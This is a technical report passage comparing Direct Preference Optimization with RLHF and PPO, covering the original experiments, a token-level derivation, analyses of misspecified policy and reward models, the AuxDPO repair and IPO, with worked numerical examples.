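For the second task, summarizing Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used the human comparisons collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. Higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, could lower PPO's win rate to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's was much steadier. On news articles,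 which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

GPT-4 is an imperfect judge. In one of the paper's dialogue examples, a user asks what 7 plus 2 is. The DPO model answers nine, then rambles about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's preferred answer is 11, and GPT-4 praised that answer as accurate. Rafailov and colleagues point out the mistake, and they ran a human study to check GPT-4's judgments of summaries. The 25 volunteers were students, recent graduates and visitors at Stanford, mostly in computer science. Each comparison was between one kind of summary and PPO's summaries at temperature 0, and the table gives the share of judgments that preferred the other summary to PPO's.

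| Judge | DPO (temperature 0.25) | Fine-tuned model before preference training (0.25) | PPO (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4, asked about main points and concision | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4, asked about main points only | 47% | 27% | 13% |

The 58% comes from 272 judgments, which would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if they were independent. Two people judged most pairs of summaries, so the margin is a little wider and DPO's lead is only just distinguishable from an even split. The winner also depends on the wording of GPT-4's instructions. Rafailov and colleagues used the wording that mentions concision for their main results because it brought GPT-4's judgments closer to the volunteers'. In the middle column, volunteers preferred the model that had received no preference training to PPO 43% of the time, so PPO had improved only modestly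 on its starting point, and a better PPO run might have erased DPO's lead.

The third task, single-turn dialogue, had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic. They tried a publicly available PPO model, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. As a rough substitute, they sampled 128 answers per prompt and kept the one that an explicit reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this or better, with far less computation per answer. The comparison shows that DPO can match a reward model used to pick the best of many samples, but it does not test reinforcement learning.

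Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO generalizes compared with an explicit reward model, and what over-optimization looks like without one. Lambert holds that DPO and reinforcement learning solve the same problem, but he also reports that later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, and in his lecture he describes DPO as a path to a good model but not the best one. These claims are consistent, because two algorithms can have the same target policy and differ in how close they get to it.

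### Deriving the same loss token by token

One objection to this view is that PPO and DPO seem to solve different problems. DPO's derivation treats a whole answer as a single action, while PPO in practice works token by token, with a value function that estimates how well a partial answer will turn out. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) respond in *From r to Q* by deriving the DPO loss from the token-level problem.

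In this version the situation s is the text so far, and the action a is the next token. Let Q*(s, a) be the total future reward, with the KL penalty included, from choosing token a and following the optimal policy from then on. Let V*(s) be the corresponding value of the text before the choice. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \exp\!\big(Q^*(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

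A language model already has this form. Its last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If the softmax first divides the logits by beta, the logits can serve as Q*. On this reading, the policy contains the values that PPO trains a separate network to estimate.

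The next step uses the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a choice into what it earns at once and the value of the situation it leads to. Substituting it into the formula above gives the log-ratio of a single token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

When these are summed over an answer, the intermediate V* terms cancel and the value after the last token is zero, so the only value left is V*(s_0), that of the prompt. It equals the β log Z(x) of the original derivation, and it also cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole answer, so the loss is the DPO loss.

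The earlier example with answers A, B and C shows what the token version adds. Suppose B and C begin with the same token and A with a different one. The reference model gives each opening token a probability of 0.5. After the shared token, it continues to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, so A, B and C keep their earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If beta is 1 and the answers receive rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at the end, the value is 1.027 at the prompt and 1.523 after the shared token.

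| Answer | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.027 | 0 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.496 | −0.523 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.496 | 0.477 | 0.973 |

The shared opening receives no reward of its own but has a positive log-ratio because it leads to the two better answers. This is an example of credit assignment, the reinforcement learning term for working out which steps were responsible for a result that arrives only at the end.

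However, a token's log-ratio is not necessarily its reward. If B and C had received 1 point for their shared opening and 1 point less at the end, every number in the table would be the same. Comparing whole answers cannot distinguish these cases. The paper proves a token-level counterpart of Theorem 1: log-ratios can express any token-level reward, up to shifts of this kind, which change neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy.

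In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in a Pythia-2.8B model that they had trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job and changed it to mention $250,000 and a management position. They then computed the log-ratio of each token's probability under the DPO model to its probability under the reference model. The false details received low values, and the other tokens changed little. These low values reflect more than how unlikely the false details were, because any improbability shared by both models cancels in the ratio. The researchers examined only a few examples qualitatively, and they call for a larger study.

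They also tested a prediction about search. Some systems improve a model's answers by exploring many partial answers and using a value function to keep the promising ones. According to the derivation, this is equivalent to looking for answers that the optimal policy makes highly probable, which beam search does by extending several of the most probable partial answers in parallel. On 256 test posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, five beams improved win rates by 10 to 15% over one beam. With more beams, win rates fell and summaries became extremely long, which the authors interpret as over-optimization.

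The same framework applies to an apparent defect of DPO, the tendency of preferred answers to become less probable during training. Averaged over the reference model's own answers, the log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy, so it drops below zero as soon as the policy moves. In the example, the average at the exact solution is −0.327. Developers who follow the 2023 recipe often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, so the drop affects those answers in particular. An exact RLHF solution with the same reference model would show the same drop. This reasoning implies that the average will fall, but not how far it will fall in a real run. The paper that makes the argument also warns that the probability moves to answers outside the data, which could cause overfitting.

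The token-level reading answers the objection that DPO ignores the sequential problem. But it cannot show that DPO has learned what people want, because its central claim holds for every language model. "From r to Q*" points out that any set of logits is the optimal Q-function of some reward, so even a model never trained on preference pairs is optimal for some reward, though probably not one anybody would choose. How close DPO comes to the true reward depends on the training data, and the paper leaves open whether DPO or a method with a separate reward model performs better.

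### What an equivalence can show

Philosophers of science have long debated when two theories are the same theory in different notation. None of the work described here is about DPO, and its application to DPO is original to this report.

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, treated a physical theory as implying statements about what people will observe in given circumstances. Two theories that imply the same statements are empirically equivalent, so no observation could favor one over the other. Quine held that they might still be different theories.

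*Respecting Boundaries* (2023) describes a large literature on when theories are equivalent and in what sense. One example is the philosopher James Weatherall's argument that two formulations of classical electromagnetism are equivalent. One formulation describes electric and magnetic fields, and the other describes potentials, which are quantities used to calculate the fields. Many different potentials give the same fields, so physicists can pick whichever is most convenient.

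Rewards in RLHF can similarly be shifted by the same amount for every answer to a prompt, because only the differences in reward between those answers matter. DPO picks one of these equivalent rewards, much as a physicist picks a convenient potential. To this extent, writing the reward in terms of the policy changes only the description, and the view that only the computation changed is right.

The analogy fails in practice. The two formulations of electromagnetism predict the same outcome for every experiment, but RLHF and DPO are procedures, and in the 2023 study they produced different summarizers from the same comparisons. Their mathematical equivalence applies only to the policies they would reach under ideal conditions.

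Two formulations can be completely equivalent and still differ in ways that matter to researchers. In his 1965 Nobel lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman said that theories with identical predictions are "not psychologically identical" to someone trying to go beyond them, because they suggest different modifications. One can also be much easier to use than another. Feynman recalled that a physicist named Slotnick had spent six months calculating how an electron scatters off a neutron in one special case. Feynman worked out the general case in an evening with his own methods, which he believed to be equivalent to the standard theory, and his result agreed with Slotnick's in the special case.

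DPO takes less compute to run than RLHF, and it has led to different follow-up research. *From r to Q* described the same loss differently, which led to the experiments on credit assignment and beam search. Lambert's lecture lists many variants that change a line or so of the loss, including some that remove the reference model. Someone working with PPO would more naturally think of enlarging the reward model or collecting new comparisons for it.

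### Four senses of "the same method"

Whether DPO is the same method as RLHF depends on whether we compare their ideal optimum, their results with finite data and a real network, their training processes, or the parts a developer can use afterwards. Theorem 1 and the results around it establish only that the ideal optimum is the same.

They do so by allowing the policy to be any distribution. A real network may be unable to represent π*, and then the two methods can produce different policies. Suppose a network can move probability between A and the other two answers but must keep B and C in their original ratio of 3 to 2. Beta is 1, the comparisons are unlimited, and RLHF has a reward model that learns the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The best policy this network can reach under the RLHF objective gives A a probability of 0.198. DPO's result depends on which comparisons people made. If nine tenths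 of the comparisons involving A were with B, DPO gives A a probability of 0.254. If nine tenths were with C, it gives A 0.134. This mix does not affect the reward model, which can fit every pair exactly, but it affects the restricted policy, which cannot.

Swamy and colleagues' result covers finite data, but it also requires the reward model and the policy to express the same set of rewards. Developers have no particular reason to meet this requirement, since they can make the reward model larger than the policy or build it from a different language model. The two methods also do not necessarily train on the same data. The statement in Lambert's book that DPO uses "literally the same data" as RLHF is true of the comparisons, but in the 2023 summarization experiment, PPO also trained on Reddit posts without comparisons, which DPO did not use.

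The training processes differ in more than DPO's lack of sampling. PPO keeps the reward fixed and gradually improves a policy that is not yet optimal for it. In DPO, the policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, and training changes that reward to fit the comparisons. *From r to Q* therefore states that DPO does not train a policy to maximize reward. If training stops early, PPO leaves a policy that is partly optimized for a fully trained reward model, while DPO leaves one that is optimal for a poorly fitted reward. Theorem 1 compares endpoints, so it has no bearing on how similar these two policies are.

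RLHF also leaves the developer with a stand-alone reward model, whereas scoring an answer with DPO requires both the policy and the reference model. But the implicit reward has other uses, and *From r to Q* discusses methods that use a small model to steer a large one. At each token, these methods take the ratio of the small model's probabilities after training to those before, raise it to a power, and multiply the large model's probabilities by the result. The paper shows that this ratio acts as a token-level value estimate, which other researchers train a separate network to produce.

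Having a separate reward model matters in practice when a developer wants to change beta. With one, the developer can keep the reward model and run PPO again with the new beta. A developer with a DPO policy knows the implicit reward, which in theory determines the best policy for every other beta. But computing that policy directly would require a sum over every possible answer, so developers usually train again on the comparisons.

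## The view that DPO estimates something different

In the last section's final example, DPO and RLHF produced different policies for a network that could not change the probabilities of two answers independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) generalizes this kind of case. It treats DPO as a statistical estimator of the reward. The estimator is misspecified, meaning that the true reward lies outside the set of rewards the model can express. RLHF searches for the best policy the network can reach, while DPO searches for the expressible reward that best predicts the recorded choices. If the network could represent every distribution, both methods would produce π*. With a real network, the resulting policies can differ greatly, and DPO can leave the policy worse than it was before training.

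### Projecting the reward onto what the policy can express

Each setting of a network's parameters gives one policy and therefore one implicit reward. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so its implicit rewards are a small subset of all possible rewards.

Gopalan and colleagues show what DPO does when the true reward r* lies outside the slice, which they call 𝓡. Let n(y₁, y₂) be the number of times the dataset compares two answers, p* the true probability that people prefer the first, and p_r the probability that a reward r predicts. With unlimited data, DPO's implicit reward is

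$$r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{y_1,\,y_2} n(y_1,y_2)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y_1 \succ y_2)\,\|\,p_r(y_1 \succ y_2)\big)$$

If people choose the first answer with probability p and the model predicts q, the average loss on that pair is −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q). This equals the KL divergence between p and q plus the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the choices are. Training can't change the entropy, so minimizing the loss means minimizing the divergence. This projects r* onto 𝓡, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

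If r* belongs to 𝓡, the sum can reach zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise the policy has to predict some pairs badly, and the weights determine which ones. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to points on a curve, the best line depends on where along the curve the points lie, and adding more points in the same places wouldn't change it.

### An example in which DPO lowers the reward

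Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with three answers and one adjustable parameter, t. The true rewards of answers 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 0. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. Training starts at t = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third and the mean reward is 1.

Raising t makes answer 1 more probable and answer 2 less probable. Relative to answer 3, the implicit rewards are βt for answer 1 and −βt for answer 2. Answer 3 therefore always ranks between the other two or ties with them, so no value of t can produce people's true ranking, which puts answer 3 last.

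If beta is 1 and the dataset compares answers 1 and 3 thirteen times as often as each of the other pairs, DPO's best fit is close to t = 0.5. The table compares the preference probabilities at t = 0.5 and t = −0.5, with the KL divergences from people's actual choices in brackets.

| Comparison | People | Policy at t = 0.5 | Policy at t = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 preferred to 3 | 73% | 62% (0.026) | 38% (0.257) |
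| Answer 2 preferred to 3 | 88% | 38% (0.549) | 62% (0.168) |
| Answer 2 preferred to 1 | 73% | 27% (0.462) | 73% (0) |

If all pairs were equally common, the divergences would total 1.04 at t = 0.5 and 0.43 at t = −0.5, so the negative value would fit better. Counting the first row thirteen times changes the totals to 1.35 and 3.51. DPO then selects the policy that ranks two of the three pairs backwards, because that policy does best on the pair that makes up most of the data.

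At t = 0.5, the three answers have probabilities of about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The best answer has lost almost half its probability, and the mean reward has fallen from 1 to about 0.88. The mean reward in this example is below 1 for every positive t.

Maximizing the true reward moves t the other way. A small increase in t from zero lowers the mean reward, because it shifts probability from answer 2, which has a reward of 2, to answer 1, which has a reward of 1, and leaves answer 3 unchanged. With a beta of 1, the RLHF objective is highest at about t = −1.0. At that point, the three answers have probabilities of 0.09, 0.66 and 0.24, and the mean reward is 1.42.

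RLHF with an accurate reward and exact optimization never lowers the mean reward below that of the starting policy, whatever the policy class. The starting policy has zero KL penalty, so its objective value equals its mean reward. The best policy in the class has an objective value at least as high, and its mean reward is at least its objective value because the KL penalty cannot be negative.

A moderate imbalance in the comparisons is enough to make DPO move t in the wrong direction. DPO raises t once comparisons of answers 1 and 3 are about 3.7 times as common as comparisons of each of the other pairs. With equal counts, DPO gives t = −0.43 and a mean reward of 1.17, which is an improvement but below the 1.42 that RLHF could reach.

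Balancing the counts does not always work, either. If the reference model starts at t = 2, equal counts lower t to 1.57 and the mean reward from 0.90 to 0.87. In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (2025), a talk on the same argument, Gopalan said such failures are hard to anticipate because they depend on the training data. A developer would already need to know the true reward to choose safe counts.

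### Why unlimited clean data does not help

More data normally improves an estimate by averaging out noise. With 15 comparisons in the example, the single comparison of answers 1 and 2 could easily come out the wrong way. With 15 million, the recorded choices would match the true probabilities almost exactly and clearly show that people prefer answer 2 to answer 1.

DPO would still end near t = 0.5, because multiplying every count by a million scales the loss without moving its minimum. The data contain the right information about answers 1 and 2, but the policy can use it only by doing worse on the comparison between answers 1 and 3, which has thirteen times the weight. Gopalan and colleagues connect this to Halbert White's 1982 work on maximum likelihood with misspecified models, where the estimate also converges to a value that depends on the distribution of the data.

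The example also rules out some other explanations of DPO's failures. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and that DPO minimizes its loss exactly, so neither bad labels nor a bad optimizer is responsible. The reference model gives every answer a probability of one third, which rules out poor coverage of the possible answers.

A different mix of comparisons or a more flexible policy would help. If a second parameter let answer 3 move separately, 𝓡 would again contain the true reward, and the imbalance would be harmless.

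### How much the argument assumes

Much of Gopalan and colleagues' analysis uses a large beta, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, where they can treat the curved set of implicit rewards as flat. The projection result and the example don't need this approximation. In the example, DPO's best fit has βt close to 0.5 for any beta, so t is positive. But their account of where RLHF ends up, and the repair they base on it, do need a large beta. Rafailov and colleagues used a default beta of 0.1 for DPO.

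The comparison also assumes that RLHF's first stage produces an accurate reward, although a reward model is a finite network too. Suppose RLHF's reward model in the example could express only scores of the form s, −s and 0. It would have to make the same compromise as DPO and would learn an s of about 0.5 from the same comparisons. Exact reinforcement learning on that reward would then produce the same policy as DPO, with t at 0.5. DPO is therefore at a disadvantage in the example because the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can't.

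The theorem also seems to describe DPO with unlimited data more directly than it describes an ordinary training run on a finite dataset. A language model cannot express every reward over all possible answers, but it usually has far more parameters than its dataset has answers. It may therefore be able to fit nearly every recorded choice, in which case the compromise between pairs would hardly arise in training. Its errors on new answers would then depend on how it generalizes.

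### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It starts from the observation that a restricted policy cannot respond to every change in the reward. Near the reference model, adding an amount δ(x, y) to the reward of each answer leaves the RLHF solution unchanged if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = 0$$

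This is the policy-gradient formula with δ in place of the advantage, so the condition means that δ contributes nothing to the gradient on average. When the policy can be any distribution, the only such changes are constants for each prompt, but a restricted policy allows many more.

In the example, the condition holds whenever answers 1 and 2 receive the same δ. The true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 are therefore the sum of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which don't affect what the policy should learn. Plain DPO has to fit all the choices using only rewards of the first kind. AuxDPO gives each answer in the dataset an extra trainable number to represent the second kind, so the sum can fit every pair exactly and the counts no longer affect the result.

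The loss is the same as DPO's, except that it adds the extra numbers to the implicit rewards and includes a penalty that enforces the condition above. Without that penalty, training could fit all the choices by adjusting only the extra numbers, leaving the policy unchanged.

With a beta of 1, AuxDPO ends at t = −0.5 in the example, where the mean reward is 1.20. This is much better than DPO's 0.88. It is lower than RLHF's 1.42 at t = −1.0 because AuxDPO's correction relies on the approximation near the reference model. At a beta of 10 the approximation is good, with AuxDPO at t = −0.050 and the RLHF optimum at −0.053.

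Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with DPO and two variants, IPO and DPOP. IPO is the alternative loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, and DPOP adds a penalty to stop the preferred answer from becoming less probable. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. The researchers trained it either on other MMLU-Pro questions, with the correct option as the preferred answer, or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

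| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects the paper lists, including law and history, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten. A second experiment measured how often each model scored a preferred answer higher than a rejected one. AuxDPO did better than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, test and training data, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them. Gopalan and colleagues also varied how much of the network they trained. AuxDPO's lead was clear when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it. This fits the theory, which predicts that misspecification does more harm when the policy is less flexible.

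The reported tables do not include results for RLHF, so they support the claim that AuxDPO is a better direct method on these tests, but not that it recovers the policy RLHF would have found.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the mechanism in the theory. If a model has more parameters than there are answers in its training data, the gradients of those answers may all be independent. The condition on the extra numbers would then force them all to be zero, making AuxDPO the same as DPO. The version for large models enforces the condition only approximately, within small batches, and adds a term that keeps the extra numbers away from zero. Those numbers might also help in another way, such as by accounting for choices that are hard to fit. A comparison with RLHF on the same data would help settle this.

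### Which model is too limited

Gopalan and colleagues mainly examine a limited policy with an accurate reward model. Shi and colleagues consider every combination of accurate and misspecified policies and reward models, assuming unlimited data and exact optimization. They judge a policy by its value under the RLHF objective with the true reward. RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes strictly better, when only the policy is misspecified. When only the reward model is misspecified, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and reaches the true optimum, because RLHF's first stage loses information that the policy could have used.

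The table gives the mean true reward for all four combinations in the three-answer example, with a beta of 1 and the same thirteen-to-one comparisons. A limited policy has only the parameter t, and a limited reward model can assign only the scores s, −s and 0.

| | Unrestricted policy | Limited policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrestricted reward model** | RLHF 1.58, DPO 1.58 | RLHF 1.42, DPO 0.88 |
| **Limited reward model** | RLHF 0.88, DPO 1.58 | RLHF 0.88, DPO 0.88 |

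If every pair were equally common, each 0.88 would become 1.17 and the winner in each cell would stay the same. The imbalance makes the loser worse than the untrained model, but the limited model would lose even without it.

The tie in the last cell, like Swamy and colleagues' result, requires the two models to have exactly the same limits. Shi and colleagues show that when both are misspecified and one can express more rewards than the other, either method can produce the better policy, even the one with the less flexible model. A more flexible model can fit the recorded choices at least as closely, but a closer fit does not guarantee a better policy.

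Shi and colleagues also consider versions of DPO that collect comparisons of the current policy's own answers. These versions can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the policy and the reward model share the same limits, but they do not always help when only the policy is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which DPO still performs worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring the two closer together.

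### An analysis that favors DPO

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion from Gopalan and colleagues. They find that when the reward model cannot represent the true reward, RLHF's error bound contains a constant that more data cannot remove, while DPO can avoid it by adjusting beta.

Their reward model computes a weighted sum of d_R features of an answer. The policy uses a weighted sum of d_P features to set the logarithm of each answer's probability, up to normalization. The best reward that the reward model can express differs from the true one by at most ε on any answer. Nika and colleagues measure how far each method's average true reward falls short of the maximum, without subtracting a KL penalty. Leaving out a term for the effect of the penalty, which appears in both bounds, and some constants,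 the bounds have the form

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + 2\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n} + \min\{2\varepsilon,\; \beta K\}$$

where n is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence between the best policy in the class and the true optimum for that beta. More comparisons shrink RLHF's first term but leave 2ε in place. In DPO's bound, a smaller beta reduces βK but increases the first term, so beta has to fall gradually as n grows. If beta is proportional to 1/√n, a hundred times as many comparisons make both terms ten times smaller, as long as K stays bounded.

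Nika and colleagues assume that the optimal policy belongs to the policy class even though the true reward lies outside the reward model's class. This puts their analysis in the lower-left cell of the table, where Shi and colleagues also find that DPO performs better. If the assumption holds exactly, K is zero and DPO has no misspecification error for tuning to remove.

Changing beta cannot fix DPO's problem in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where the policy class does not contain the optimum. DPO keeps βt near 0.5, so lowering beta to 0.1 raises t to about 5. The policy then gives answer 1 more than 99% of the probability, for a mean reward of 0.99. Smaller betas bring the mean reward closer to 1 but never above it. With an accurate reward, RLHF's mean reward would approach 2 as beta shrinks, because the policy could put more probability on answer 2.

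The analyses therefore disagree mostly because they differ in which model they allow to be too limited. The evidence also differs in strength. Nika and colleagues' results for a misspecified reward are upper bounds, so they don't prove that RLHF must suffer the constant error. Gopalan and colleagues' example proves that DPO's failure can occur, but not that it is common.

In Nika and colleagues' analysis, RLHF has an advantage over DPO when the reward model can express the true reward and the reward needs many fewer features than the policy. With beta set to suit the sample size n, the bound on DPO's error is proportional to √(d_P/n) and the bound on RLHF's is proportional to √(d_R/n), where d_P and d_R are the numbers of policy and reward features. If the policy had 100 times as many features as the reward, DPO would need about 100 times as many comparisons as RLHF to reach the same bound.

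### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Shi and colleagues argue that in a language model the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too limited, because the function it has to represent is harder. A reward model only has to score the finished answer, while a policy has to choose each token based on all the possible continuations, their rewards and their probabilities under the reference model.

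In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, a reward model could assign a score of zero to the opening token shared by B and C. DPO's log-ratio for that token had to be 0.496, a value that depended on how likely the reference model was to continue to B or to C.

This can make DPO need more data even when neither model is misspecified. Shi and colleagues study a task with two-token answers, in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity by using only a few features. The policy must also account for the value of the second token, which can make all d features matter. Here, with n samples, the squared error in the learned reward differences is at most on the order of k log d / n for a reward model, but at least on the order of d / n for DPO.

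If 50 of 10,000 features matter, k log d is about 460, so DPO's error would be roughly 20 times as large, ignoring constants. But the lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least on the order of d², or 100 million comparisons here. To get the smaller error, the reward model also needs an estimator that limits how many features it uses. Shi and colleagues give a second estimator that is practical to compute, but its error bound is of order √(k log d / n), which is larger than d / n at these sample sizes. The proof therefore shows that a reward model can have an advantage in principle, but not that an ordinary one, trained without that limit, would have it.

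Shi and colleagues' small-scale experiments suggest the same thing. They trained GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset. As the number of comparisons fell, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did.

Shi and colleagues also tested the effects of misspecification, with an existing harmlessness-scoring model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the true reward and a limited policy, and DPO did better with a limited reward model and a fully trainable policy. When both were limited, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to their reward model being weaker than the policy. They ran each experiment three times. The DPO runs used fresh answers from the current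 policy instead of a fixed dataset.

Shi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the 2023 film-review experiment and suggest that DPO beat PPO there because PPO's learned reward model was weak. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the true reward.

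## The view that the reward can be given up

DPO's derivation starts from a reward and ends with a loss that contains only probabilities. Some researchers conclude that the reward and its assumptions are still present in the log-ratio, and that a method could work directly from the preferences instead. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made this case in October 2023, five months after DPO appeared. Later methods have dropped other parts of the derivation, including the reference model.

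### An objective made of preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the reward with a function of preference probabilities. The policy π supplies an answer y, and a fixed opponent μ supplies another answer, y′. In practice, μ is whatever model wrote the answers in the dataset. With p(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a person prefers y, the objective for a single prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

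Here Ψ can be any function that never falls as the probability rises. It sets how much each gain in preference probability is worth.

RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)). If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds undo its logistic function and give r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which does not affect the optimal policy, so the objective reduces to that of RLHF.

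A policy with a higher average reward can still give answers that people prefer less often. When reward differences are the log-odds of preference, increasing the difference by 1 raises a preference probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 99% only to 99.63%. Suppose one policy gives an answer with a reward of 10 in 40% of cases and an answer with a reward of 0 otherwise, while another always gives an answer with a reward of 3. The first policy has the higher average reward, 4 against 3, but people would prefer the second policy's answer 57% of the time. Which policy is better depends on whether winning by a large margin makes up for losing more often.

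### When one answer always wins

The log-odds also have no upper limit. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and everybody prefers the first. The Bradley–Terry model can predict a 100% preference only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by exp(gap/beta), which is infinite for any beta. The second answer therefore gets zero probability whether beta is 0.1 or 1,000, and the KL penalty has no effect.

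Small samples often look unanimous, even if true unanimity is rare. If 80% of people prefer the first answer and three of them vote, all three choose it about half the time. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that some public datasets have only one labeled pair per prompt. Every preference in such data looks unanimous, so the minimum of the DPO loss does not depend on the reference model. At that minimum, an answer that appears once and loses has zero probability because of a single vote.

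Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed this with policies with only three possible answers. The data contained three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO converged to a policy that always gave a, whatever the value of beta.

The argument does not show that RLHF is better in principle, because an RLHF reward model trained to the minimum of its loss would have the same infinite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO share a solution as long as some finite reward fits the choices best, even when the choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. When choices are unanimous, no finite reward fits them best, and both methods push the reward gap toward infinity.

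They expect RLHF to be more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits. If the reward model stops at a gap of 4 between the two answers, the losing answer keeps a probability of 1.8% at a beta of 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise treats the learned reward as an important source of regularization that DPO gives up. But developers can also stop DPO early, and its updates weaken as the gap grows, so a short run may end far from the limit described by the always-wins argument.

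### A finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the probability itself, Ψ(q) = q. Each answer's reward is then its win rate against μ, which cannot exceed 1, and the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(p(y \succ \mu)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose μ gives the two answers in the example equally often. Each answer is then compared with itself half the time, which counts as a win probability of 0.5, so the overall win rates are 0.75 and 0.25. The optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.51 when beta is 10, 0.62 when beta is 1 and 0.993 when beta is 0.1, so beta again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

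Like DPO, IPO trains on pairs without reinforcement learning. If h is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

On a unanimous pair, DPO keeps raising h, while IPO lowers h again if it passes 1/(2β). IPO counts each comparison twice, once as a win with a target of 1/β and once as a loss with a target of 0, and the squared error is smallest halfway between them. When β is 1, the halfway point is 0.5, which again gives the better answer a probability of 0.62.

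When votes on a pair are split, the best h is proportional to the preferred answer's lead over 50%.

| Share preferring the first answer | Gap DPO aims at | Gap IPO aims at |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1/β | 0.23/β |
| 88% | 2/β | 0.38/β |
| 100% | infinite | 0.5/β |

In the running example with answers A, B and C, IPO cannot meet all its targets at once, because two steps of 0.23 do not add up to 0.38. It instead uses the differences between the answers' win rates, which are 0.296, 0.5 and 0.704 if μ gives the three answers equally often. Both differences are then 0.204, so IPO with a beta of 0.204 gives exactly the same policy as RLHF with a beta of 1. The policies match because the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced. With unevenly spaced rewards, generally no beta would make the policies match.

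*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO trains the policy toward the same implicit reward gap of 1/2 on every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means a 62% preference. When each pair has one label, IPO pushes answers of nearly equal quality too far apart and keeps the gap too small when one answer is much better.

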